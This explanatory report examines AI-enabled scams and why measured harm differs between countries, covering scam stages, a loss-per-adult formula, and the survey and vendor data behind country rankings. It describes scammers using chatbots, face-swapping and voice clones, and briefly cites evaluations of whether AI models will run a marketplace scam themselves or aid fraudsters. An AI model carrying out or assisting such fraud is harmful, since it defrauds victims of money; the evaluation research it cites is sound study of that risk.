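# Why AI-enabled fraud harms some countries more than others

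## What an AI-enabled scam is and how its harm is counted

A scam is a deception that leads a person to hand over money, or information that someone then uses to take money. An AI-enabled scam uses material that artificial intelligence has produced or adapted, such as a message, voice, video, translation or passport photograph, to deceive the victim or pass an identity check. Most of these deceptions are old. Swartz, Marwick and Larson, in *ScamGPT*, a primer on generative AI and fraud, call the technology a "force multiplier" for tactics that scammers already had. Their short list of scams that AI made possible includes the fake kidnapping, in which a parent hears a clone of their child's voice.

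Police forces, banks, survey companies and firms that sell fraud protection all publish figures on these scams, and the figures differ widely from country to country. This is partly because people in some countries lose more, and partly because the figures are collected in different ways. A difference caused by the method of collection is called a measurement artefact.

### One scam, from greeting to cash-out

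In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance online over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia.

The scam begins when an operator sets up social media profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each and sends a "wrong number" text or a dating-app greeting to many strangers. In the first few conversations, the operator collects the target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience, and drops people who have little money or rarely answer. Insiders described routine use of ChatGPT at this stage to translate messages into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and some teams were trying out models that vary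 the opening line.

Persuasion takes weeks or months. The operator pastes the victim's messages into the model, asks for a reply, and has the model reword it in the voice of, say, an "upper-class professional". If the victim wants to see a face, the operator makes a short video call with face-swapping software. Other scams persuade the victim within minutes, using a cloned voice or a deepfake (a fabricated video of a real person). Swartz and colleagues describe an employee of the British design firm Arup who joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief executive and other senior staff, and then sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers. They also describe a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and took $750.

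At the payment stage of romance-baiting, a senior operator takes over, opens an account for the victim on a fake trading site, and lets them withdraw some early "winnings" to show that the site works. The victim then deposits larger sums, and is charged invented fees when they ask for the money back. This is authorised payment fraud, also called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the scammer tricks the victim into making the payments. In unauthorised payment fraud, someone else makes the payment without the account holder's consent, for instance with a stolen password.

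Whether the victim authorised the payment matters to both the bank and the victim. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points out that in an authorised payment the login, device and timing all look normal because the real customer is making it. The same paper cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment network. In 2023 those banks reimbursed victims of authorised scams 12% of the time and victims of unauthorised fraud 38% of the time.

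Victims who pay by bank transfer usually send the money to a mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on. These accounts are often rented or opened with false documents. Some holders don't know they are helping to move stolen money, because the scammers recruited them through a fake job offer or romance. AI can help by making the identity documents used to open the accounts. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists such documents among the fakes that the FBI has seen, along with social profiles, voice clones and videos.

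The last step is cash-out, in which scammers move the stolen money through a chain of transfers or convert it into cryptocurrency. Victims are usually slow to notice the scam. The *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) comes from the BBB Institute, the educational arm of the Better Business Bureaus, which run a public site for scam reports in the United States and Canada. In its survey, nearly four in five of the people who lost money had dealt with the scammer for more than a day before they suspected anything. Where transfers settle in seconds, scammers can cash out long before the victim suspects anything.

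Organisations differ on which cases count as scams. The US Federal Reserve's classification scheme, published by FedPayments Improvement, defines a scam as deception or manipulation "intended to achieve financial gain", and includes cases that end in an unauthorised payment. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a policy guide from the British security institute RUSI, uses "scam" as the everyday word for authorised payment fraud alone. If a caller posing as a bank persuades someone to reveal a security code and then empties the account, that person is a scam victim under the American scheme but not under the British guide. Two countries with identical crimes would therefore publish different scam totals if one used the American definition and the other used the British one.

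### Three totals that people confuse

A headline about "AI fraud losses" can refer to any of three sums. Total scam losses are the money people lost to scams of every kind. AI-involved losses are the part lost to scams that used AI at some step. AI-caused losses are the money victims would have kept if scammers had never had AI.

The first two can differ widely, as the FBI's 2025 figures show. Its complaint centre, IC3, received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 453,000 of them concerned cyber-enabled fraud, with losses above $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI also published a separate AI figure for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses.

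The FBI's AI figure is only a rough guide to losses involving AI. It counts complaints that "contained references" to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, and the FBI itself said the number could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims rarely know who or what wrote a message. When the BBB Institute ran a keyword search on its own reports, the search missed scams where nobody noticed the AI and wrongly included robocalls, ordinary chatbots and fake job adverts for people to train AI systems.

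Comparing one country's losses to AI scams with another's losses to all fraud can reverse which country appears to lose more. An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), lists "$893 million in US losses" and "£1.28 billion in UK fraud" as harm from criminals' use of AI. The British figure almost certainly covers all payment fraud, because *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gives nearly £1.3 billion as what individuals in Britain lose each year to payment fraud and scams, with or without AI. Anyone who took the entry at face value would conclude that the British, with about a fifth of the American population, lose more to AI scams than Americans do.

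Losses caused by AI are harder still to count, because that requires a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. FBI complaints that mention AI average about $40,000 in losses, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints, but most of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Based on the FBI investment fraud figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), investment fraud makes up about a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and it is by far the most expensive type. The average loss to investment fraud is roughly $144,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,000 overall. For all other crimes, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. AI may not cause even the remaining gap, since people who lost a great deal have more reason to look into how it happened.

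Romance-baiting shows the opposite problem. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed after mid-2024 reported using ChatGPT daily, so AI-involved losses may already be close to all losses from this scam. But the insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model. The compounds would evidently carry on without AI, though it is unknown how much less they would earn. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which tests how much useful help models give a would-be fraudster, reports that it is hard to measure what access to AI adds to complex crime.

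### Loss per adult

A country's scam harm breaks down into five terms:

**expected loss per adult = exposure rate × share who respond × share of those who pay × average loss × (1 − share recovered)**

The exposure rate is the share of adults who encountered a scam attempt in a given period. Multiplying it by the share of those adults who respond and the share of responders who pay gives the victimisation rate, the share of adults who lost money. The average loss is per victim over the whole period, so it has to include repeat losses. These are common, as 14.7% of the BBB Institute's survey respondents had lost money to scams at least three times. The share recovered is a share of the money lost, not of the victims.

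Here is the formula for two invented countries.

| | Country A (invented) | Country B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share who respond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of responders who pay | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average loss | $1,500 | $200 |
| Share recovered | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| **Victimisation rate** | **4%** | **12%** |
| **Loss per adult** | **$48** | **$22.80** |
| Average income | $45,000 | $2,000 |
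| **Loss as a share of income** | **about 0.1%** | **about 1.1%** |

In Country A, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4% of adults become victims. They lose $1,500 each, which averages $60 across all adults, or $48 after recoveries. In Country B, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of adults become victims. They lose $200 each, which averages $24 across all adults, or $22.80 after recoveries. Country A loses more dollars per adult, but Country B has three times as many victims per head and loses about ten times as large a share of its income. Neither ranking is the correct one, and a table that gives only dollar losses will put rich countries at the top.

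The BBB Institute uses a similar formula to rank types of scam. Its risk index multiplies exposure, susceptibility and the median loss relative to the median for all scams. Investment and cryptocurrency scams rank first although they are 1.4% of reports, because 77.4% of those reports include a loss and the median loss is $5,000. Online purchase scams are 28.4% of reports and rank third, with a median loss of $68. Scammers seem to choose which of the three factors to increase. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, sorted 102,054 reports from the same site and found some scams built for wide exposure, some for a high rate of payment and some for large sums.

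Real values exist for the middle terms. A 2019 FINRA Foundation survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam found that 47% never engaged, 30% engaged and lost nothing, and 23% engaged and lost money. The share who respond is therefore 0.53, and the share of responders who pay is about 0.43. But the survey covers only people who reported a scam, so combining its 0.43 with an exposure rate from a survey of the general public would give a number that describes neither group. Laboratory tests cover fewer terms. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which examines whether AI models will run a marketplace scam themselves, scores them on two of the five: how many targets pay and how much.

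The formula also gives AI-caused losses a definite meaning. Suppose every scammer in Country A uses AI to polish messages, and this raises the share of responders who pay from 0.08 to 0.10. Scam losses then rise from $38.40 to $48 per adult. The full $48 is AI-involved, but only the $9.60 increase is AI-caused. As more scammers adopt AI, AI-involved losses approach total losses and stop providing any separate information.

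### Which terms the proposed causes would change

Payment systems mostly affect the end of the formula. If instant transfers cut the share recovered in Country A from 0.2 to 0.05, the loss rises from $48 to $57 per adult. The same change would barely affect Country B, where victims already recover almost nothing. Easier payment might also raise the share of responders who pay. Rules that make banks refund victims raise the share recovered by moving the loss to the bank. If banks in Country B refunded half of the losses, victims' losses would fall to $12 per adult, but 12% of adults would still fall for a scam. Such rules reduce victimisation only if they lead banks to stop payments before they go through.

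Language first affects exposure. AI translation lets scammers write to people in languages no operator could use before, and filters that cannot process a language let more of those messages through. If Country B's exposure rate rose from 0.6 to 0.8 as a result, its victimisation rate would rise from 12% to 16% and its loss to $30.40. More natural wording could also raise the response and payment shares.

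Enforcement reduces the number of attempts through arrests and increases the share recovered through quick freezes of mule accounts. Income mainly affects the average loss, because victims can lose only what they can raise, and it also determines how much a given loss hurts. Country B's victim loses $200, a tenth of a year's income, while Country A's victim loses $1,500, about a thirtieth.

Income may also affect exposure, and AI could change how. The operators whom Gressel and colleagues studied drop poor targets early because each conversation takes weeks of labour. Swartz and colleagues argue that automation and voice cloning make it profitable to pursue even small sums. A testable conjecture is that labour costs have kept the more elaborate scams away from people with little money, so cheap automated conversation would raise exposure most in poorer countries.

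### From losses to official figures

The number that a police force publishes is not one of the five terms, because it also depends on the reporting rate, the share of victims who told a named body such as the police or a bank. Suppose one victim in five reports in Country A and one in fifty in Country B. If police records then showed victims as 0.8% of adults in Country A and 0.24% in Country B, Country A would appear to have more than three times Country B's victim rate, although its true rate is a third of Country B's.

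Reporting rates can be very low. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the United States complain to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons victims don't report.

Low reporting also distorts the terms in the formula. In the BBB Institute's data for 2025, 64.9% of Canadian reports included a loss, against 39.8% of consumer reports overall. This gap is more likely to come from differences in reporting than from Canadians being easier to fool. Canada has about a ninth of the two countries' combined population but sent in 2.2% of the reports, which suggests that Canadians seldom use the site unless they have lost money, while many Americans also report failed attempts.

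Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to establish whether deepfake investment scams in the United States became more harmful per person exposed between 2024 and 2025. Losses and exposure had both probably risen, but the researchers could not tell which had risen faster, so they marked the question "unclassifiable". To estimate exposure to voice-clone fraud, they suggest combining census data with scam exposure rates from surveys, which do not depend on people filing complaints.

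## What surveys of the public show

Surveys can reach the many victims who never report to an official body. Gallup found that victims in the United States reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal police. But surveys have errors too, because people forget small losses, guess at large ones and hide embarrassing ones, and because those who answer online questionnaires are not a representative sample of any country.

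The international surveys all show that people in poorer countries lose money to scams more often than people in richer ones. Their estimates of how often people lose money differ, and their estimates of how much they lose differ much more.

### Twelve countries, one questionnaire

Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024) asked 8,369 adults in 12 countries the same questions for *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*. Seven of the countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Belgium, Sweden, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania), and the others are South Korea, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Mexico. The researchers work at Google, which paid for the study. The polling company Morning Consult collected between 504 and 782 responses in each country, using about 55 panel providers, firms that recruit people online to answer questionnaires.

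The central question was "In the past year, have you been the target of a scam?" Respondents could answer no, don't know, yes without losing money, or yes and lost money. The researchers left "scam" undefined because a narrow definition might have excluded cases that people commonly count as scams. Respondents who had been targeted then described their most recent scam.

On average, 15% of a country's respondents had lost money. South Africa had the highest rate, 25%, and South Korea had 7%. Each of the two had about 780 respondents, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for South Africa and 2 for South Korea, far too small to explain the gap. Surveying people online doesn't explain it either. In South Africa, where fewer than 80% of people have internet access, the researchers matched their sample to internet users instead of all adults. But even if a quarter of South African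 adults were offline and none of them had lost money, the national rate would still be about 19%, well over twice South Korea's.

Houtti and colleagues also found that the share of people who lost money tended to be higher in countries with lower national income per head. Across the 12 countries, Spearman's rank correlation between the two was −0.73, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same ranking). If income and losses were unrelated, a correlation this strong would turn up about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007).

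The correlation between income and losing money is imprecise because it is based on only twelve countries. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.25 to −0.92, or from weak to nearly perfect. The researchers also looked at the charts first and then computed correlations where they saw a pattern. They reported eleven, so a strict correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.0045. This correlation narrowly misses that threshold, but three others with income meet it. In poorer countries, more of the scams offered a job, an investment or some other way to make money (−0.90), more people wanted to report a scam but did not know how (−0.82), and more of the people who paid did so by mobile phone (−0.79).

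The mobile-payment result is the most relevant to the argument about instant transfers, but it is weak evidence. Only respondents who had sent the scammer money themselves answered that question, and in South Korea 7% of the sample is about 55 people. Houtti and colleagues suggest that real-time payments may do more harm in less affluent countries, but they acknowledge that the pattern may only reflect how people bank, since someone who does all their banking on a phone will also pay a scammer that way. The survey has no comparison group of people who encountered the same scam but could only pay by a slower method.

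Poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, scarcer jobs and weaker policing, and a sample of 12 countries is too small to separate these factors. The researchers point to local causes, linking South Africa's many job scams to its 32.1% unemployment rate and Indonesia's lottery scams, the most common type there at 30%, to a boom in illegal gambling.

The survey does show that exposure and vulnerability differ. Across the 12 countries, the share of people scammers targeted was almost unrelated to the share of those targets who lost money (a correlation of 0.04). In Egypt, Mexico and Sweden, scammers targeted few people, but a high share of those targets lost money. A country with low exposure can therefore still do badly on the later terms of the loss formula.

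Reporting differed so much that police records could hide the entire gap in scam victims between South Africa and South Korea. Across the survey, about half of the people who had encountered a scam did not report it to anyone. In South Korea 54% did not, and 57% of those who did report went to the authorities, so at most 26% of cases reached them. In South Africa only 16% of those who reported went to the authorities, which would be about 8% of cases if half of South Africans reported, in line with the average. If the same shares applied to people who lost money, about 1.8% of South Korean adults and 2% of South African adults would have reported to the authorities, although the survey found more than three times as many victims in South Africa.

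### A larger survey and its shares of GDP

The figures that newspapers quote most often come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit whose members include banks, technology companies such as Google, and firms that sell fraud protection. Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company, supported GASA's *Global State of Scams 2025* (2025), and its chief executive used his page of the report to argue that banks should adopt AI as standard. A company that sells fraud prevention gains from a large total, which is a reason to check how GASA calculated its totals.

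GASA and the research agency Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets for the 2025 edition, usually 1,000 per market, with a 15-minute online questionnaire. Twenty-three percent of respondents had lost money to scams in the past 12 months. The rate was 41% in both Africa and South America, compared with 20% in Europe and 19% in Asia. Kenya had the highest rate, 53%. This second, much larger survey found the same broad pattern as Houtti and colleagues. Age explains little of this pattern, because Gen Z and millennial respondents lost money only slightly more often than the global average (27% and 26%).

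Average losses showed the opposite pattern, ranging from $2,885 per victim in Austria to $113 in Romania. As with the two invented countries in the loss formula, poorer countries had more victims and richer ones had bigger losses. The details are less reliable, because GASA's written summary names Japan as the country with the highest average loss, while its charts show Austria. The summary also names Denmark as the European country where the most people lost money, while the charts show Ireland.

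GASA estimated that losses equaled 11.3% of GDP in Nigeria and 10.9% in Kenya. Pakistan came third at 2.5%, and the United States was at 0.2%. GASA extrapolated these losses from survey samples. In the American sample, 558 of 2,500 people had lost money. GASA applied that proportion to 267 million adults to get 59.6 million victims, then multiplied by the average loss of $1,086.70 to reach $64.8 billion.

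If 53% of Kenyan adults lost money and the total was 10.9% of GDP, the average victim lost about a fifth of Kenya's GDP per adult, or more than ten weeks of output. The average American victim lost about 1% of US GDP per adult. Poor victims may well lose a larger share of their income, but it is odd that Kenyan victims also lost more in dollars than victims in South Africa, a much richer country. South Africa's average loss was $130, one of the ten lowest. Kenya was not among those ten, so its average was above $192. Pakistan's average was $140, and 39% of Pakistanis had lost money. Nigeria and Kenya differ from the other countries mainly in the size of the average loss, which is the least stable number in the calculation.

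A few large losses can greatly raise an average. Suppose 530 of 1,000 respondents lost money, 520 of them $100 each and ten of them $20,000 each. The average loss is about $475, but without those ten people it is $100. To limit this effect, GASA automatically removed the highest 2% of reported amounts in 2025, and up to 5% in countries with many extreme answers. The published averages therefore depend heavily on a cutoff that differed between countries.

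The makeup of the panel also matters more in a poor country than in a rich one. About half of GASA's respondents worldwide had a university degree, and only 5% had not finished secondary school. GASA set quotas for age, gender and region, but not for education or income. An online sample of 1,000 Kenyans probably has far more money to lose than Kenyans in general, yet GASA applied the sample's losses to every adult and divided the total by national GDP. If, for example, people like the panel's members made up 40% of Kenyan adults, and the others lost money half as often and lost a quarter as much each time, Kenya's estimated losses would fall from 10.9% of GDP to about 5.2%.

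The shares also move too much from year to year to reflect only real changes in fraud. Houtti and colleagues cite GASA's 2023 report for losses above 3% of GDP in Kenya, Vietnam, Thailand and Brazil. Two years later, Kenya's share had risen to 10.9%, Brazil's had fallen to 0.8%, and Vietnam's and Thailand's were below 0.7%. EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026) reports that GASA put Thai losses for 2026 at 65.86 billion baht, which is about 0.35% of GDP. Actual fraud in Thailand did not fall by nine-tenths in three years. Estimates for neighbouring countries differ just as implausibly. GASA put Swedish losses in 2025 at 0.02% of GDP, while the 6.9 billion kroner in GASA's *State of Scams in Denmark 2025* (2025) is about 0.2% of Danish GDP, ten times the Swedish share.

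Losses as a share of GDP are therefore a poor guide to which countries suffer most. The share of people who lost money is more reliable because a large loss counts the same as a small one, but the next edition of the survey showed that this number also depends on how the question is asked.

### Two changes of method

GASA's *Global Losses to Scammers Exceed $1 Trillion* (2023) reported that 25.5% of 49,459 people in 43 countries had lost money to scams or identity theft. GASA's total for losses then fell 57%, from $1.03 trillion in 2024 to $442 billion in 2025, for reasons that have little to do with crime. Earlier editions had extrapolated to the whole world, while the 2025 figure covered only the 42 markets in the survey. The 2025 edition also introduced the new quotas and removed the highest answers. GASA advised caution in comparing the years.

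The 2026 change went further, because it altered who counts as a victim. In 2025, GASA had asked all respondents, in one question, how much money they had lost to scams. GASA's *Measuring What Matters* describes the replacement, a series of gates:

1. GASA asked whether the person had encountered a scam in the past 12 months.
2. Those who answered yes saw a list of common scam types and could add others.
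3. Those who had interacted with at least one scam said whether it led to a financial loss. Sending money counted, and so did sharing personal information that someone later used to steal money.
4. Those who had lost money picked a range for the amount. If the range lay in the top half of the losses reported in 2025, GASA asked them to confirm or change it.
5. They then typed the exact amount, and people in the top half again had a chance to correct it.
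6. GASA deleted answers that contradicted each other. It also deleted losses larger than the household's annual income, unless the person reported going into debt or gave an explanation that fitted the sum.

GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), which covers 58,900 adults in 42 markets, reports that 9% lost money to scams, down from 23% the year before, even though more people had encountered them.

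| | Met a scam, 2025 | Met a scam, 2026 | Lost money, 2025 | Lost money, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 70% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| Europe | 66% | 75% | 20% | 6% |
| Asia | 67% | 71% | 19% | 9% |

GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) reports that the share fell from 22% to 9% in the United States. Both this figure and the European one, from GASA's *State of Scams in Europe* (2026), include losses of data as well as money, so the fall in money losses alone may be steeper.

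Careless answers could explain much of the old figure. Some members of online panels click through a questionnaire without reading it, and when few people have been victims, even a small number of false answers changes the result. Suppose 5% of a country's adults lost money, and 30% of its panel answers at random, saying yes half the time. The survey will show that 18.5% lost money. If only 5% of the panel is careless, it will show about 7%. Two countries with the same share of victims could therefore look very different because one has a worse panel. Asking people to confirm their answers screens out careless respondents.

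The new design may also miss real victims. In 2025 everyone saw descriptions of particular scams, such as paying for goods that never came. In 2026 only people who had already said they had encountered a scam saw the descriptions. A buyer who thinks of a missing parcel as bad service would answer no to that first question and never see them. The true rate could lie between the two editions' figures, though the added checks make the lower one the better guess.

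The change affected some regions more than others, which matters more for comparing countries than the drop itself. In 2025 Europe's rate was only a point above Asia's, but in 2026 Asia's was one and a half times Europe's. The samples are large (22,260 in Europe and 17,460 in Asia), so chance can account for less than half a point in either region. The old question probably inflated Europe's figure more than Asia's. The alternative, that European losses collapsed within a year while Asian losses held up, is far less likely. The United States was three points above Asia in 2025 and level with it in 2026.

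*More Filipinos encounter scams in 2026* (Nuval, 2026) reports that exposure rose from 77% to 84% of Filipino adults, and EconoTimes reports a rise from 72% to 79% in Thailand. These seven-point rises could equally come from a regional wave of scams or from the new wording. The worldwide exposure figure is also uncertain. GASA's page gives 75%, but the headline of its press release for the same report, *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), gives "nearly two in three", which A24's *Küresel Dolandırıcılık Raporu* (2026) reports as 64%. All three give 9% as the share of people who lost money.

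Estimated losses did not fall in step with the number of victims. GASA's estimate for Denmark rose from 6.9 billion kroner in 2025 to 10.1 billion in 2026. The average European loss in 2026 was $2,735, according to GASA's *Three in Four Europeans Hit by Scams* (2026), which is higher than any average in the 2025 ranking except Austria's. The screening questions probably removed many people with small or doubtful losses, which would raise the average. GASA's 2026 rules also list no automatic cut of the highest amounts, so a large loss now stays in the data if the victim can account for it. A change in a country's total between these two editions is therefore almost no evidence of a change in its scammers' activity.

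The separate questions allow an estimate of the early terms of the loss formula from a single sample. Worldwide, 75% of adults met a scam, 35% interacted with a scammer and 9% lost money. The share of exposed adults who respond is therefore 0.47, and the share of responders who pay is 0.26. In the United States the exposure rate was 82%, with shares of 0.52 and 0.21. In Asia it was 71%, with shares of 0.62 and about 0.20. Fewer adults in Asia than in the United States met a scam, but more of those who did responded, so about 9% lost money in both places. The U.S. share of responders who pay is about half the 0.43 in the FINRA Foundation's survey, which is expected because that survey covered only people who had reported a scam.

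Only the 2025 edition compares regions on the last term, recovery. About 20% of victims in Africa and South America got at least some of their money back, compared with more than 40% in the Middle East and Oceania. These figures don't measure the share of lost money that was recovered.

### One national estimate, step by step

GASA published its calculation for France, where 129 of 2,410 respondents (5.4%) had lost money. It extrapolated that share to 2,901,896 adults, multiplied by an average loss of €1,573, and arrived at a total of €4,654,687,678.

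The example GASA chose to demonstrate its method contains a small arithmetic error, of 2%. Multiplying 2,901,896 by €1,573 gives about €4.56 billion, not €4.65 billion. Somebody seems to have swapped two digits, because a total of €4,564,687,678 would match the average almost to the cent.

Sampling error is much larger. With 129 victims among 2,410 people, the true share could plausibly be between about 4.5% and 6.3%, which means 2.4 to 3.4 million victims and, at the same average loss, €3.8 billion to €5.3 billion. This range leaves out uncertainty in the average loss. Each victim in the sample stands for about 22,500 French adults, so one respondent with a loss of €50,000 would add €1.1 billion, nearly a quarter of the national total. Margins of error also don't account for the possibility that people on online panels differ from other people, and GASA could not reduce that error by surveying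 more of them.

Comparisons between countries are affected by errors in both countries' surveys. *One in four Spaniards either lose money or give up personal data* (The Olive Press, 2026) gives GASA's figures for Spain as €6.65 billion lost in total and €1,811 per victim. Dividing the total by the loss per victim gives about 3.7 million victims, or roughly 9% of Spanish adults. That is probably too far above France's 5.4% for sampling error to explain, and the method was the same in both countries, so Spain may well have more victims per head. The evidence that Spain loses about twice as much money per adult is weaker, because a few respondents could shift the average loss in either country.

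### When other pollsters ask

Several pollsters have surveyed the United States, and their results differ considerably. Houtti and colleagues cite a 2017 FTC survey in which almost 16% of consumers had been victims of fraud in the past year. GASA's figures are 22% for 2025 and 9% for 2026. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 17% of adults had been scammed into giving away money, though this may cover more than one year. The same poll found that 92% of adults encounter scam attempts at least once a month, whereas GASA found that only 82% encountered one in a whole year. These two findings are inconsistent unless people need more prompting to remember scams than GASA's question gave them.

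*After the scam* (2026) reports a survey of 21,000 adults in 14 markets by LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, which sells identity checks and other services against financial crime. It found that 26% had personally been targets of a financial scam in the past two years and that 42% of those had lost money, or about 11% of all adults surveyed. GASA's exposure rate is almost three times as high for half the period, but its loss rate is fairly close, at 9% in one year. People evidently differ a great deal over whether an obvious spam message makes them a "target", and much less over whether they lost money. Victimisation rates are therefore more reliable than exposure rates for comparing countries, provided that one pollster asked people in every country the same question in the same year.

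### Asking people about AI

None of the questions that Houtti and colleagues analysed was about AI, and the GASA loss figures cover scams of every kind. Some surveys include questions about AI, but the results are hard to believe. In GASA's 2024 surveys, nearly half of Danish respondents but only 5% of Swedish ones reported deepfake scams.

A nine-to-one gap in real exposure between Denmark and Sweden is implausible. The two neighbours have similar incomes and closely related languages, so a scammer who can make a convincing fake video for one can make it for the other at almost no extra cost. The Danish figure is also high beside GASA's 2025 survey of Denmark, in which nearly half of adults reported being scammed by any method, mainly through dubious online shopping adverts. The Danish figure for 2024 makes more sense if it counted people who had only seen a deepfake, or thought they had.

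Survey respondents can rarely tell whether a scammer used AI, any more than the people who complain to the FBI can. A good voice clone succeeds because the victim takes it for the real voice. Errors go both ways. People who never noticed the AI answer no, and people who have read a lot about deepfakes answer yes when they saw an ordinary doctored photograph. The share who report an AI-enabled scam is therefore:

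**reported share = true share × share of real cases noticed + (1 − true share) × share of false alarms**

Surveys can show a large gap between two countries even if AI-enabled scams reach the same share of adults in both. Suppose that share is 30%. In the first country, after months of news about deepfakes, people notice half of the real cases, and 40% of those who met no AI-enabled scam wrongly believe they did. The survey shows 15% + 28% = 43%. In the second, people notice a tenth of the real cases, and only 2% of those who met no such scam believe they did. The survey shows 3% + 1.4%, or about 4%. This gap is close to the one between Denmark and Sweden.

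The worldwide figures have the same weakness. In LSEG's (2026) survey, one in five people said they had encountered an AI-enabled scam, but only 26% had been personally targeted by any financial scam. Either three-quarters of all targets correctly recognised the use of AI, or many people counted scams they had seen or heard about. The second explanation is more plausible, and would make the one-in-five figure a measure of awareness as much as of exposure.

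Pollsters could better measure AI-enabled fraud by asking people what they saw and heard, such as whether a video showed a well-known person recommending an investment, or whether a caller sounded like a relative who later denied making the call. Victims can answer these questions without knowing anything about the technology, and researchers could then compare the answers across countries. The questions would still miss AI-written text, because it gives victims no sign that AI was used.

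## What identity-verification and fraud-detection firms record

Firms that screen customers for banks, betting sites and dating apps use software that logs every attempt it examines, so their data doesn't depend, as surveys do, on what people remember and are willing to admit. Many of the country rankings in news stories about AI fraud come from these logs. The figures come from companies that sell screening services, and they mostly don't measure scams.

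### How a firm arrives at a country's rate

Someone who opens a bank account online often has to photograph an identity document and take a selfie or short video. A verification firm's software examines the images, and sometimes the phone that sent them, and then passes or flags the applicant. The firm's published rate is a simple division:

**fraud rate = attempts flagged ÷ checks run for the firm's own customers**

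Identity-verification and fraud-detection firms sell their services to businesses. Sumsub (2025), a verification firm with more than 4,000 business clients, flagged 2.2% of its checks that year. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also screens online transactions, mainly checks devices rather than passports. TransUnion (2025) divides suspected fraud attempts by "all transactions assessed", which include logins and payments as well as new accounts.

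The fraud attempts that these firms flag usually fail, and the intended victim is often a business, so a flagged attempt does not mean that a consumer lost money. Among frauds that applicants commit themselves, Sumsub found that the most common were invented identities (21%) and chargeback abuse (16%), in which a buyer wrongly reverses a payment. Scammers also appear in these logs when they open mule accounts with forged documents. But the software has little to flag in authorised payment fraud, because the real customer makes the payment. The fraud rate that these firms report therefore does not match any of the five terms in the loss formula.

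Only part of the fraud these firms record involves AI. Sumsub found that AI tools produced about 2% of the forged documents it caught in 2025.

### The newest figures disagree about the worst region

In Sumsub's *Identity Fraud Report 2025-2026*, the global fraud rate rose from 2.0% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024, then fell to 2.2%. Iraq had the highest national rate, at 9.7%. The highest rates in other regions were in Pakistan (5.9%), Tanzania (5.0%), Argentina (3.8%), Latvia (3.7%) and the United States (1.4%). Sumsub also reports that deepfake attempts rose 2,100% in the Maldives. According to Sumsub figures published by ITEdgeNews, an African technology site, deepfake attempts rose 967% in Zambia, while the overall fraud rate in Nigeria fell 54%, to 2.7%. ITEdgeNews attributes the Nigerian decline to police crackdowns and the linking of SIM cards to identity numbers.

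Three newer sets of figures allow a comparison of regions. Africa Business' *Africa Leads Global iGaming Fraud as AI Identity Scams Rise* (2026) reports Sumsub's data on online gambling. The 2027 edition of the *Identity Fraud Report*, from Entrust, another verification firm, covers the period up to August 2026. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) covers 2025.

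| Firm | What it counts | Period | Highest region | Lowest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumsub, via Africa Business | Fraud at online gambling firms | January to March 2026 | Africa, 2.54% | North America, 0.44% |
| Entrust | Forged documents | September 2025 to August 2026 | Americas, 5.7% | Europe, 1.7% |
| TransUnion | Suspected fraud in online transactions | 2025 | Asia, 5.9% | Europe, 2.1% |

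Each firm ranks a different region highest. This is partly because they group countries differently, since Entrust compares only three regions and TransUnion's Asia covers only India, Hong Kong and the Philippines. But grouping doesn't explain why Entrust's rate for the Americas is more than three times its rate for Europe, while in Sumsub's gambling data Latin America is level with Europe and North America is far below it.

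### Who buys the checks

A vendor sees only the industries and countries where it has clients, and fraud rates vary widely between industries. TransUnion suspected fraud in 15.6% of online gambling transactions in Kenya, but in only 2.3% of all Kenyan transactions. If a large betting site joined its network and accounted for a tenth of the Kenyan transactions it recorded, at that higher rate, Kenya's figure would rise from 2.3% to about 3.6% even if fraud in the country had not increased.

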